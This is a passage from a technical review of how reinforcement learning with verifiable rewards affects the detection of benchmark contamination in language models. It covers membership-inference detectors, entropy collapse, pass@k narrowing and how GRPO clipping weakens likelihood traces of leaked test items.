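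Dai and colleagues ran the detectors only on the reference solutions. Since RLVR trains on rollouts, the model's own answers might still contain a likelihood trace. Their result does show that an auditor cannot detect RLVR training on a problem by computing the loss on its published solution, although this method works for SFT.

### When the reward depends on the text

Reinforcement learning can produce a membership signal in the likelihoods if the reward depends on the wording of the item. The best example is itself a detection method. Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, propose the Active Data Reconstruction Attack (ADRA), in which the auditor gives the suspect model further training. They assume that a model can learn to reproduce a text more easily if it has trained on that text before. The method works as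 follows:

1. The auditor splits each candidate text into an opening and a continuation.
2. The model receives the opening and writes several possible continuations.
3. The auditor rewards each one according to how closely its words match the true continuation, and updates the model with GRPO.
4. After a number of such updates, the model writes new continuations, and their similarity to the true one is the membership score.

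A reward for similarity alone might teach the model to reproduce any text, whether or not it was in the earlier training data. ADRA therefore compares each rollout with a pool that contains the true continuation and several taken from other candidates, and the reward is the similarity to the best match in the pool. If the model already has some trace of the true text, its rollouts should tend to match that one. A variant, ADRA+, starts from a likelihood-based estimate $p$ of the probability that the item is a member. Its expected reward is

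$$p \cdot c_{\text{all}} + (1-p) \cdot c_{\text{others}}$$

where $c_{\text{all}}$ is the best match in the whole pool and $c_{\text{others}}$ is the best match among the continuations from other candidates. The true text thus has more influence on the reward when the item already looks like a member.

Yin and colleagues contaminated Tulu2-7B, an open language model, by applying SFT to mathematics problems with solutions. On a random split of olympiad problems, ADRA reached an AUROC of 0.671 and ADRA+ reached 0.705, compared with 0.537 for the plain loss. Subtracting the loss under a second, uncontaminated model did about as well as ADRA+, at 0.703. On AIME problems, ADRA+ reached 0.859 and the best likelihood-based method reached 0.783, but the members came from 2021 to 2024 and the non-members from 2025, so differences between the years may have contributed to these scores.

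Further SFT did not work as a substitute for reinforcement learning in this method. As training continued, the AUROC rose with reinforcement learning and fell with SFT. The two gradients suggest that this happens because SFT on the candidate texts directly raises the likelihood of each one, member or not, which hides the difference the auditor is looking for. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already produces some of the time.

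Dai and colleagues also applied their internal measures to ADRA, again using Tulu2-7B. Both variants reduced used information overall, by as much as 0.83 nats in the later layers, but ADRA+ reduced it less for members than for non-members. At the final layer the difference was about 0.18 nats on AIME and 0.20 on the olympiad problems, similar in size to the effect of SFT in the MATH-500 test. There was no comparable difference in decodable information. Dai and colleagues conclude that the strength of a likelihood signal depends on how much the training signal depends on the item's own text. SFT trains on the whole text, ADRA rewards similarity to it, and RLVR checks only the final answer. By this account, reinforcement learning does not in itself prevent a likelihood signal.

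The comparison with ADRA supports this conclusion but does not isolate the cause. The models and problems differ from those in the MATH-500 test, and each AIME sample had only 16 members and 16 non-members. ADRA also rewards similarity to the text of members and non-members alike, so the difference between them must come from the earlier SFT, and the reward brings it out. In ADRA+, part of the difference may come from the likelihood-based estimate in the reward. The effect was weakest on a set of Wikipedia texts for which that estimate was no better than chance, but the exposure there came from pretraining rather than SFT, which could also explain the weaker effect. A cleaner test would repeat the MATH-500 experiment with the same model and members, but reward resemblance to the reference solution as well as a correct answer.

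## How does RLVR change the probabilities of a model's own answers?

RLVR makes the model's own correct rollouts more probable, even though it does not train on the reference solution. Training on a problem could therefore leave a trace in the finished model's answers to it. An auditor can look for this trace by sampling new answers and measuring how probable or varied they are. But the trace is hard to interpret because RLVR also makes a model more confident on problems it never trained on.

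### How entropy collapses

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the loss of entropy as a feedback loop. An update raises the probability of tokens that led to correct answers. This concentrates the model's choices, so it tries fewer alternatives and finds fewer new ways to succeed. The next update reinforces an even narrower set of answers. The process ends in what researchers call entropy collapse, where the model is nearly certain of every token and training has few alternatives left to compare.

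Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, work out when a single update lowers entropy. For a model that stores a separate logit for each possible choice $a$, a small policy-gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the entropy by approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta \; \mathrm{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(a),\; \pi(a)\,A(a)\big)$$

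The covariance is positive, and entropy falls, when the model's more probable choices also tend to have higher advantages. Reinforcing a rare correct choice raises entropy.

The earlier example with three solution paths shows both cases. Its entropy falls from 0.702 to 0.616 after the RLVR step, a drop of 0.086, compared with the 0.075 that the formula predicts. If the path with probability 0.68 is instead the wrong one and the other two are correct, the same kind of step raises the entropy to 0.764, because it takes probability from the most likely path.

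In practice, the first case dominates. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, the covariance stayed positive throughout, and the changes in entropy closely followed it. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) likewise found that entropy-lowering updates consistently outweighed entropy-raising ones under GRPO, until the entropy levelled off. Cui and colleagues also found a larger covariance on easy problems than on hard ones. Entropy may therefore end up lower on an easy problem than on a hard one, even if the model trained on both equally often.

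### Trading entropy for accuracy

Most of the collapse happens early. Cui and colleagues ran RLVR for 2,400 steps on 11 models from four families, with nothing in the training to protect entropy. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. They could describe the relation between the two with a simple curve:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here $R$ is accuracy on validation problems, $H$ is the average token entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and dataset. If, for illustration, $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.6$, accuracy is 0.33 at an entropy of 1, 0.44 at 0.5 and 0.50 at zero. Each equal drop in entropy raises accuracy by less than the one before, and accuracy cannot exceed $b - a$. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted final accuracy with an average error of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics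 and 1.9 in programming.

Cui and colleagues caution that the relation is not universal, since experiments with other models or with answers from outside the model had shown different entropy patterns. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, derives the curve as a special case of an idealised model of training in which probability only moves among a fixed set of solution strategies. The general version has $e^{H/\kappa}$ in place of $e^{H}$, where $\kappa$ depends on how many strategies are almost as good as the best one. Both versions describe a whole model, so an auditor cannot use them to calculate how much entropy one problem would have kept if the developer had left it out of training.

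A general fall in entropy also lowers the perplexity of a model's own answers. Tao and colleagues observed entropy collapse on clean problems as well as contaminated ones, and concluded that entropy alone is an unreliable sign of membership. The size of the effect may depend on the subject. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy fell on prompts as well as on responses, and fell faster on prompts from the training domain than on others. An auditor who compares a suspect mathematics benchmark with clean problems from another field could therefore mistake the effect of general mathematics training for membership.

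### The tokens that matter

The change is also uneven within an answer. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens in Qwen3-8B's answers to competition problems. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01, and 20% exceeded 0.672. The low-entropy tokens mostly completed a word or a formula. The high-entropy tokens, called forking tokens in the paper, were often words such as "however", "since" or "suppose", where the reasoning could go in different directions.

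They then trained models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. One update can usually raise a token's probability by at most 20%, and a change in DAPO called clip-higher relaxes this limit to 28%. Under the 20% limit, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.90 can rise to 1. The limit therefore mainly restrains rare tokens, whose reinforcement would raise entropy.

Wang, Yu and colleagues computed the gradient from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, and this matched or beat training on all tokens. The average score over six mathematics benchmarks was 70.7 with this method and 66.6 with all tokens for a model with 32 billion parameters, and 54.2 and 53.7 for one with 8 billion. Training on the other 80% gave much worse results. A minority of tokens therefore accounts for nearly all the useful learning, although the experiment did not measure how far their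 probabilities moved.

The forks mostly stayed in the same places during training. In a 14-billion-parameter model, about 87% of the positions with the highest entropy were the same before and after 1,360 steps. Under DAPO, the tokens with the highest initial entropy tended to gain entropy, contrary to the usual entropy collapse. Wang, Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to clip-higher. An auditor who does not know the training recipe therefore cannot assume that RLVR has made the forks in a model's answers more certain.

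### Fewer solutions under repeated sampling

Researchers measure the loss of alternatives with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1 - (1-p)^k$. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 shows how many problems a model can solve when given 256 attempts at each.

RLVR can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 80% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 0.16 to 0.40, but average pass@256 falls from 0.997 to 0.61, because 256 attempts would almost certainly solve the second problem before training but would usually fail afterwards.

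Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RLVR models did better with few attempts, but their base models caught up and overtook them as $k$ grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RLVR version at $k = 128$. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 declined. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. Among the hardest school mathematics problems that each model solved in GSM8K, the base model produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25.

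Yue and colleagues also measured the base model's perplexity on the RLVR model's answers, using 16 answers from each model to each of two AIME problems. These perplexities fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so RLVR had favoured answers that were already likely under the base model. This small test suggests a further difficulty for an auditor, since a model may give an answer a high probability because it was likely under the base model, whether or not the problem was in the RLVR data.

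*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) measured the narrowing on problems the model had not trained on. It used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target, because a program can list every valid solution. Between steps 50 and 275 of one training run, pass@1 rose from 0.051 to 0.285, while the share of valid solutions found in 320 attempts fell from 0.337 to 0.111.

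Most of the change came at the start of a solution. Zhou and Li computed the loss on valid solutions written by a program. Between steps 25 and 275, it rose by 4.50 nats per token up to the first arithmetic operator, but by only 0.28 nats per token after it. The model could still complete many of the neglected solutions. When they supplied the first number and operator, the rate of valid completions of the intended kind rose from 0.018 to 0.212. RLVR can thus make a correct solution much less probable on a problem outside its training data without removing the model's ability to complete it.

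### Does the narrowing have to happen?

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR does not give models new reasoning ability. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that a falling average can hide gains. In their experiments, some problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of others. They attribute these losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight rollouts is correct, the estimated success rate of 1/8 already gives a pass@256 of almost exactly 1. Further updates cannot improve it, but they keep concentrating the model's answers. From the fifth to the twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256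 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by training only on problems where every rollout in the group was wrong. Pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from such groups, and they contain no correct answer to reinforce, so the updates can only work by making wrong answers less likely.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, looks instead at problems that the base model rarely solves. At a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight rollouts contain no correct answer and so give no reward gradient. Meanwhile, updates from other problems keep changing the shared weights, so the rare correct answer can disappear before training reinforces it. On this account, the model's answers to a test item in the training pool could become less varied even if that item contributed nothing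 to the updates responsible.

Liu proves that, in the idealised model, any shift of probability that raises pass@1 also lowers the success rate on at least one problem if each strategy is the only way to solve certain problems. The proof fails if one strategy works on nearly all problems, because probability can then shift to that strategy without lowering the success rate on any problem. Which case real models resemble is an empirical question.

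Attempts to preserve entropy have had mixed results. The simplest method is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random. *STARE* (2026) reports that doing this during training only delays entropy collapse. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature after training, until the RLVR model's entropy matched the base model's. The RLVR model's pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's, so low entropy explains only part of the narrowing. They also compared six RLVR algorithms, including DAPO, and found only small differences in pass@256.

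Methods that train differently on different problems have done better. Zhou applies GRPO only to problems the base model solves at least once in eight attempts. On the rest, the method penalises the model for drifting from the base model. Across three training runs, it achieved higher pass@1 and pass@256 than ordinary GRPO. Chen and colleagues concentrate training on problems where it could still extend what the model can solve, and their method improved average pass@k for a wide range of $k$.

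Earlier stages of training may also affect how much RLVR narrows a model's answers. Zhou and Li measured the entropy of the first calculation in models' answers. Applying RLVR directly to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model reduced this entropy from 1.06 to 0.74. In OLMo-3, an open model of similar size that went through SFT and preference training first, it fell only from 1.27 to 1.14 during RLVR, and pass@64 rose from 0.784 to 0.828. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not identify the cause, but the OLMo-3 result shows that RLVR can raise accuracy with little narrowing. Narrowing is still common in standard runs, but its size depends on the training recipe, so the same level of entropy or variety can mean different things in different models.

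### Problems seen and unseen in training

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, looked for a trace specific to training problems in the variety of a model's answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps, or about six passes through the data, once with GRPO and once with DAPO. At several checkpoints they sampled 32 answers to each of 300 training problems and measured three kinds of diversity:

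- Lexical diversity is the proportion of distinct word sequences, with a correction for length.
- Logical diversity depends on how often pairs of answers support or contradict one another.
- Semantic diversity is one minus the average similarity of the answers' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning.

All three measures fell steadily under both algorithms, even though DAPO uses clip-higher to encourage exploration. These measurements cover only training problems, so they are not enough to separate the effect of a problem being in the training set from the general narrowing.

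For that comparison, Zhang, Yue and colleagues counted three-word fragments that appeared in at least half of the answers to the same problem. They used another language model to sort the fragments into restatements of the problem, stock phrases and symbolic reasoning steps, such as pieces of equations. The table gives the number of symbolic fragments.

| Training step | Seen problems | Unseen problems | Difference |
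|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 856 | 840 | 16 |
| 100 | 2,240 | 1,684 | 556 |
| 150 | 3,817 | 2,639 | 1,178 |
| 200 | 4,673 | 3,476 | 1,197 |

The two counts were nearly equal at step 50, which makes it less likely that the seen problems led to more repetitive answers from the start. After that, the count grew by 3,817 on seen problems and by 2,636 on unseen ones, so roughly 70% as much growth occurred without any training on the problem. Almost all of the extra repetition on seen problems appeared between steps 50 and 150, and in the last 50 steps the two counts grew at nearly the same rate. Longer answers contain more fragments, so part of the growth in both counts could be due to changes in length.

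The researchers also grouped the answers to each problem by the symbolic fragments they shared. Two or fewer groups were enough for 22 of 49 seen problems (45%) and 11 of 49 unseen ones (22%). The model had usually settled on a few ways of solving a problem rather than one, and on fewer for problems it had trained on. A simple 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 41 percentage points, so the direction is fairly well supported but the size is uncertain. The gap was smaller with a limit of four groups, which was enough for 67% of seen problems and 55% of unseen ones. Zhang, Yue and colleagues build a detector on this extra similarity between answers.

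Accuracy can also rise on the training problems alone. In Chen and colleagues' run, accuracy on the training set rose from 68.7% to 77.1% after the fifth pass, while accuracy on separate validation problems stayed at around 72%.

These results fit a large shift that affects all problems and a smaller one confined to the training problems. The smaller shift should be easier to detect in the variety of sampled answers than in average token probability, because the choice between two solutions may depend on very few tokens. If a model chooses between two solutions at a single token, and training changes the odds from 50:50 to 90:10, the entropy at that token falls by 0.37 nats. Averaged over a 500-token answer, the fall is less than 0.001 nats, far too small to stand out from ordinary differences between problems. But the chance that two sampled answers use the same solution rises from 50% to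 82%.

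## Can reward training also weaken traces left by earlier training?

In the MATH-500 experiment, the model had no likelihood trace of the test items at the start, and RLVR did not create one. But test items can also enter during SFT and leave a trace that detectors find before RLVR begins. Wang et al. (ICLR 2026) measured what happens to such a trace. They applied SFT to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on data that included half of each of six benchmarks, then ran ten detectors. After that, they trained the model with GRPO on problems filtered to remove any overlap with the benchmarks, and ran the detectors again.

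Averaged over the six benchmarks, AUROC fell from 0.755 to 0.613 for the loss, from 0.750 to 0.613 for Min-K%, and from 0.891 to 0.801 for the simplified version of LiRA. In a longer GRPO run, the AUROC of the loss fell to 0.508, which is close to guessing, while LiRA's was still 0.718.

These detectors scored the model's own answers, and Wang and colleagues did not report whether the SFT solutions themselves also became harder to recognise.

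### Two distributions moving together

An AUROC is easier to interpret as a distance between two groups of scores. Suppose that the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of the same width, and that the averages lie $d$ standard deviations apart. The difference between a random member's score and a random non-member's score then has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so the member scores higher with probability

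$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. An AUROC of 0.755 corresponds to a separation of 0.98 standard deviations, and 0.613 to one of 0.40. Before GRPO, about 84% of members would score above the average non-member. Afterwards about 66% would, and with no separation at all it would be 50%. If an auditor set the threshold to flag 5% of non-members, the share of members flagged would drop from 25% to 11%.

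Wang and colleagues repeated the measurement with other models and subjects. The table shows the results for the loss, with separations calculated from the formula.

| Model | Test items | AUROC before GRPO | AUROC after | Separation before | Separation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Six benchmarks | 0.608 | 0.523 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Six benchmarks | 0.755 | 0.613 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
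| Qwen2.5-14B | Six benchmarks | 0.800 | 0.703 | 1.19 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Six benchmarks | 0.853 | 0.680 | 1.49 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 0.649 | 0.543 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Law, history, health and similar subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 0.937 | 0.887 | 2.17 | 1.71 |

The separation shrank in every row. On MMLU-Pro the AUROC fell by only 0.05, but the separation fell by 0.45, slightly more than in programming. The AUROC fell so little because the MMLU-Pro members were so far from the non-members at the start that the loss could still identify them well afterwards. In the main experiment, LiRA's AUROC also fell by less than that of the loss, but its separation fell by almost as much, from 1.74 to 1.20 (0.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.57 for the loss). LiRA remained the better detector because it had been better before GRPO.

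The six-benchmark averages need some care because half of each average comes from three benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023) with only 100 problems in total. With 15 members and 15 non-members, an AUROC near 0.5 is uncertain by about ±0.2. LiRA's AUROC on AIME 2024 rose from 0.82 to 0.88, although Wang and colleagues describe the decrease as consistent across all detectors and benchmarks. The larger benchmarks give firmer evidence. The loss detector's AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.55 on OlympiadBench, which has 674 problems, and by about 0.09 on Minerva and the science benchmark GPQA.

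Five of the ten detectors, including CDD and Min-K%++, had averages below 0.56 before GRPO, so their results after it reveal little about its effect. The evidence that GRPO weakened the trace comes from the detectors that worked beforehand.

Including the leaked problems in the GRPO data as well had mixed effects. The loss fell further in the 7B Qwen model, to 0.588, but fell less in the Llama model, to 0.771 instead of 0.680. Repeating the leaked problems during RLVR can therefore leave the earlier trace either weaker or stronger than training on clean problems would.

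### Does the inflated test score disappear too?

Two results from Wang and colleagues suggest that the trace does not weaken simply because the model forgets the leaked problems. More SFT on clean data did not reduce detection by a comparable amount, so further training alone does not explain the fall. After GRPO, the contaminated model also still scored 7.14 percentage points higher than a model trained with clean SFT.

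That second comparison is not quite fair because the clean model had received no GRPO. The table compares models that went through the same stages, using their average accuracy (in percent) on the six benchmarks.

| Model | SFT data | After SFT | After SFT and clean GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | With leaked problems | 47.23 | 45.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Clean | 38.41 | 40.53 |
| | Difference | 8.82 | 5.02 |
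| Llama-3.1-8B | With leaked problems | 40.68 | 41.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Clean | 33.25 | 35.37 |
| | Difference | 7.43 | 6.31 |

Against the fairer baseline, the contaminated Qwen model's advantage after GRPO is 5.02 points, 57% of what it was before. GRPO raised the clean model's score and lowered the contaminated one's. The Llama model kept 85% of its advantage. Much of the inflation therefore remains, as Wang and colleagues maintain, but the Qwen result is consistent with some forgetting. The averages also have no error bars, and the small benchmarks again have a large weight in them.

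In the Llama model, the likelihood separation fell by more than half, but most of the score inflation remained. A low detector score after RLVR is therefore poor evidence that a benchmark result is sound.

### The loss gap in two parts

To explain this effect mathematically, Wang and colleagues define the loss gap $G$ as the average loss on non-members minus the average loss on members, counting only correct answers that the model writes itself. SFT on the members makes $G$ positive. $G$ shrinks if an update lowers the loss more on non-members than on members.

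For one problem $x$, they show that a small update changes the average loss on correct answers by approximately

$$\Delta_x \approx -\eta\,\mu(x) + \eta\,\beta(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The term $\mu(x)$ is the average push, which measures how strongly the update raises the probability of tokens in correct answers. The term $\beta(x)$ is a covariance, which is positive when answers with a higher loss get a larger push. The change in $G$ is the average of $\Delta_x$ over non-members minus its average over members.

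The formula has two parts because an update changes both the loss of each answer and how often the model writes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes two correct answers to a problem equally often, with losses of 0.3 and 0.7. The average loss is 0.50. If an update lowers both losses by 0.02, the average falls to 0.48, and the push accounts for this drop. If the update also makes the model write the low-loss answer 60% of the time, the average falls further, to 0.44. The covariance accounts for this extra drop, and it is negative here because the answer with the lower loss became more common.

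GRPO weights each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model sampled the answer. When clipping stops a token's update, this weight becomes zero. Wang and colleagues argue that clipping mostly affects correct answers with an unusually high loss. These answers are then reinforced less than ordinary ones, which makes the covariance more negative and lowers the average loss. Correct answers to non-members vary more, so the effect should be greater for non-members and should move their average loss towards that of members.

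The argument is different for plain rejection sampling (RAFT), which trains only on the model's correct answers. Under RAFT, the push is larger for non-members because the model has more to learn on them, which narrows the gap, but the covariance is positive and also larger for non-members, which widens it. The formula doesn't determine which effect is stronger, so Wang and colleagues rely on the experiment to show that the two roughly cancel.

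### Training with and without clipping

To test the role of clipping, Wang and colleagues compared several training methods, each starting from the same contaminated Qwen model. One of them, RAFT++, adds the probability ratio and clipping to rejection sampling. The table shows the average AUROC of the loss.

| Training after the SFT leak | Clipping | Loss AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.755 | – |
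| Rejection sampling (RAFT) | No | 0.775 | +0.020 |
| RAFT++ | Yes | 0.576 | −0.179 |
| RAFT++ | Removed | 0.744 | −0.011 |
| GRPO | Yes | 0.613 | −0.142 |
| GRPO | Removed | 0.733 | −0.022 |

The large falls occurred only with clipping. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between GRPO and SFT would be, because the two runs in each pair, one pair for GRPO and one for RAFT++, differ in only one part of the objective. It also rules out the simpler explanation that any training on rewarded answers hides the trace. Answer length does not explain the results either, because it changed little under GRPO and was similar under rejection sampling, where the trace survived.

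However, the runs being compared may have differed in length, because each ended at a fixed length or just before the model collapsed, whichever came first. Removing clipping tends to make training less stable, so the runs without it may have been shorter, and a shorter run would leave more of the trace in place even if clipping had no effect. Detection also weakened somewhat with rejection sampling. In the longest run that used it, LiRA's average fell from 0.891 to 0.820, with about two thirds of the fall on Minerva.

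### How well does the explanation fit the experiment?

The ablation supports the claim that clipping matters, but the mathematical explanation of why is less secure. It assumes that GRPO trains on both members and non-members, but in the main experiment GRPO trained on neither. It also assumes a tabular model, which stores a separate set of probabilities for every problem and every partial answer. Training such a model on other problems would not change its answers to a benchmark problem, so the theorem, taken literally, predicts no change in the loss gap. The observed fall in the gap must come from weights that the model uses for many problems, which the theorem leaves out.

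The GRPO run that included the leaked problems does not match the assumptions either. It trained on members but not non-members, so in a tabular model the gap could shrink only if the loss on members rose.

The signs of the main terms also rest on two plausible claims, for which Wang and colleagues report no measurements. They reason that correct answers with high loss reach the clipping limit more often, and that non-members have more of these answers. The first claim fits with the limit restraining rare tokens more than common ones. The second is reasonable for a model that has trained on the members, though the size of the difference in a real model is unknown.

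A shrinking loss gap would not necessarily lower the AUROC, which depends on the gap relative to the spread of the scores. If the gap fell from 0.10 to 0.05 and the standard deviation within each group also fell from 0.10 to 0.05, their ratio would stay at 1 and the AUROC at 0.76. Entropy collapse can reduce both the gap and the spread. The theorem describes only the gap, but the detector results show that the gap shrank faster than the spread.

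Wang and colleagues also suggest, more generally, that reasoning models may gain as much confidence on similar problems they have never seen as on those they have. This explanation gives clipping no special role, and it fits the use of clean problems in GRPO better than the tabular argument does. By itself, though, it does not explain why the trace survived when they removed clipping. Both accounts could be partly right if clipping affects how far the model's confidence spreads from one problem to another.

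### Evidence from other models

Several 2026 studies bear on these results, but none tracks the same SFT members before and after RLVR. Dai and colleagues come closest in method. They found that loss rose equally for members and non-members, which would leave an existing gap between the two intact. However, their model started with no gap, and they scored reference solutions rather than the model's own answers, so their result neither confirms nor contradicts the fall that Wang and colleagues found.

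*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that traces can survive. It tested the open OLMo models, whose training data is public, on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The models had trained on the members during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and SFT that uses selected high-quality text. The developers then applied SFT, preference training and RLVR. On the finished OLMo 2 models, five detectors still had an average AUROC of 0.87 at 7B and 0.97 at 32B. For OLMo 3, the averages were 0.97 and 0.99. Differences in wording can hardly explain these results, because a classifier that used only the text of the problems had an AUROC of 0.52.

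Later training therefore does not always remove a strong trace of a text. The study does not show whether RLVR changed the trace, because Shi, Xiang and colleagues measured only the finished models. Each member also occurred about six times in the training corpus, and the RLVR data for OLMo 2 included GSM8K problems. It may matter most that the detectors scored the original text. A model could still assign unusually high probability to a text it trained on while its new answers to members and non-members look alike. Scoring the SFT solutions from Wang and colleagues' experiment before and after GRPO would test this directly.

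Some evidence suggests that the change affects more than output probabilities. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise members from the model's internal representation of a problem and its answer. Its average AUROC on three benchmarks fell from 0.66 before GRPO to 0.51 after. But the fall was uneven. AUROC dropped from 0.80 to 0.46 on GPQA, where the test set had only about 40 problems, and only from 0.59 to 0.57 on OlympiadBench.

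In a large training run, the SFT trace may be weak before any RLVR takes place. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) used SFT to train an OLMo 3 model on 2.15 million examples. Even with the training answers available, the loss gave an average AUROC of only 0.54, and the best detector, Min-K%++, reached 0.58. In smaller runs that all included the same members, the AUROC of Min-K% fell from 0.80 with 10,000 training examples to 0.50 with 100,000. Subtracting the base model's score raised the AUROC to 0.73 in the 100,000-example run, but by at most 0.02 in the run with 2.15 million.

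The experimental setup used by Wang and colleagues limits how far their results extend to commercial models. Their small SFT dataset repeated the leaked problems, which left a detectable trace for later training to weaken. When a detector performs at chance on a model that went through far larger SFT and then RLVR, an auditor cannot tell which stage was responsible. Zhang, Liu and Wei do not resolve this, because they tested their RL-trained model on problems from the RL data and not on those from the earlier SFT data.

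### What a weaker signal means for an audit

A detector that separates single items poorly may still reveal contamination of a whole benchmark, because small differences add up over many items. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out how many items this takes. They point out that a finding of "no evidence" can mean either that the benchmark is clean or that the audit was too weak to detect a leak. For a test based on the average score, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real leak, the required number of items is approximately

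$$m \approx \left(\frac{2.486}{\alpha\, e}\right)^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the proportion of items that leaked and $e$ is the difference between the average scores of leaked and clean items, divided by the standard deviation of the clean scores. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, $e$ is the separation $d$ from the AUROC formula.

If half of the items had leaked, the audit would need about 26 items before GRPO and about 150 after it, based on the separations for the loss in the main experiment. If only a tenth had leaked, it would need about 650 before and 3,800 after. The number of items needed grows nearly sixfold in both cases because it depends on the square of the separation. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so if half of them had leaked, it would be just large enough before GRPO and far too small afterwards.

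These numbers are useful for comparison but not as exact targets. When Shihab and colleagues tested the formula, its estimate of how many items are needed was unreliable in all nine settings that passed their validity checks, mainly because the approximation is inaccurate for small samples. The formula also assumes that the auditor has clean items comparable to the benchmark and knows how the suspect model scores them. Those scores must be measured after RLVR, because RLVR changes the model's confidence even on problems it has never seen.

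## How do likelihood-based detectors score on models trained with RLVR?

In the MATH-500 test, detection using the loss and Min-K% of the reference solutions stayed at chance after RLVR. Other studies run the older detectors on the RLVR model's own answers and get conflicting results, with published AUROCs for perplexity ranging from 0.36 to 0.74. Small samples explain some of this spread, but the choice of non-members probably explains more.

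### The RL-MIA benchmark

Tao and colleagues built a benchmark called RL-MIA to study contamination that enters during RLVR. The main tests use three kinds of problem:

- **AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.** Half of each 30-problem set goes into a pool of about 46,000 other mathematics problems. Each leaked problem appears twice in training.
- **Knights and Knaves.** In these puzzles some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. The pool contains 50 leaked puzzles and 950 others, and another 50 stay out.
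- **SAT.** These puzzles ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The pool contains 50 leaked puzzles and 450 others, and again 50 stay out.

Each leaked puzzle appears three times. A computer program generates both kinds of puzzle, so any signal on them is unlikely to come from pretraining. But AIME 2024 may have been in some of the models' pretraining data.

The table gives the AUROCs of five older detectors on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after RLVR. The last column gives the average AUROCs for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct.

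| Detector | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Knights and Knaves | SAT | Average | Average, DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Min-K% | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| ReCaLL | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| CDD | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The choice of RLVR algorithm made little difference to the detectors' scores. Tao and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on Knights and Knaves with GRPO, DAPO and PPO. PPO is an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards instead of comparing rollouts within a group. The five detectors scored between 0.41 and 0.54 across all three. Because all three algorithms normally use clipping, this comparison does not test Wang and colleagues' claim that clipping helps hide an SFT leak.

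Tao and colleagues also report F1, which combines precision with the share of members found. F1 can look good even when a detector is useless. On Knights and Knaves, perplexity has an F1 of 0.67 but an AUROC of 0.47. A detector that flagged every item in a set that is half members would also have an F1 of 0.67, because it would find all the members with a precision of 0.5.

### How large is the sampling error?

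If a detector cannot separate $m$ members from $n$ non-members at all, its measured AUROC still varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

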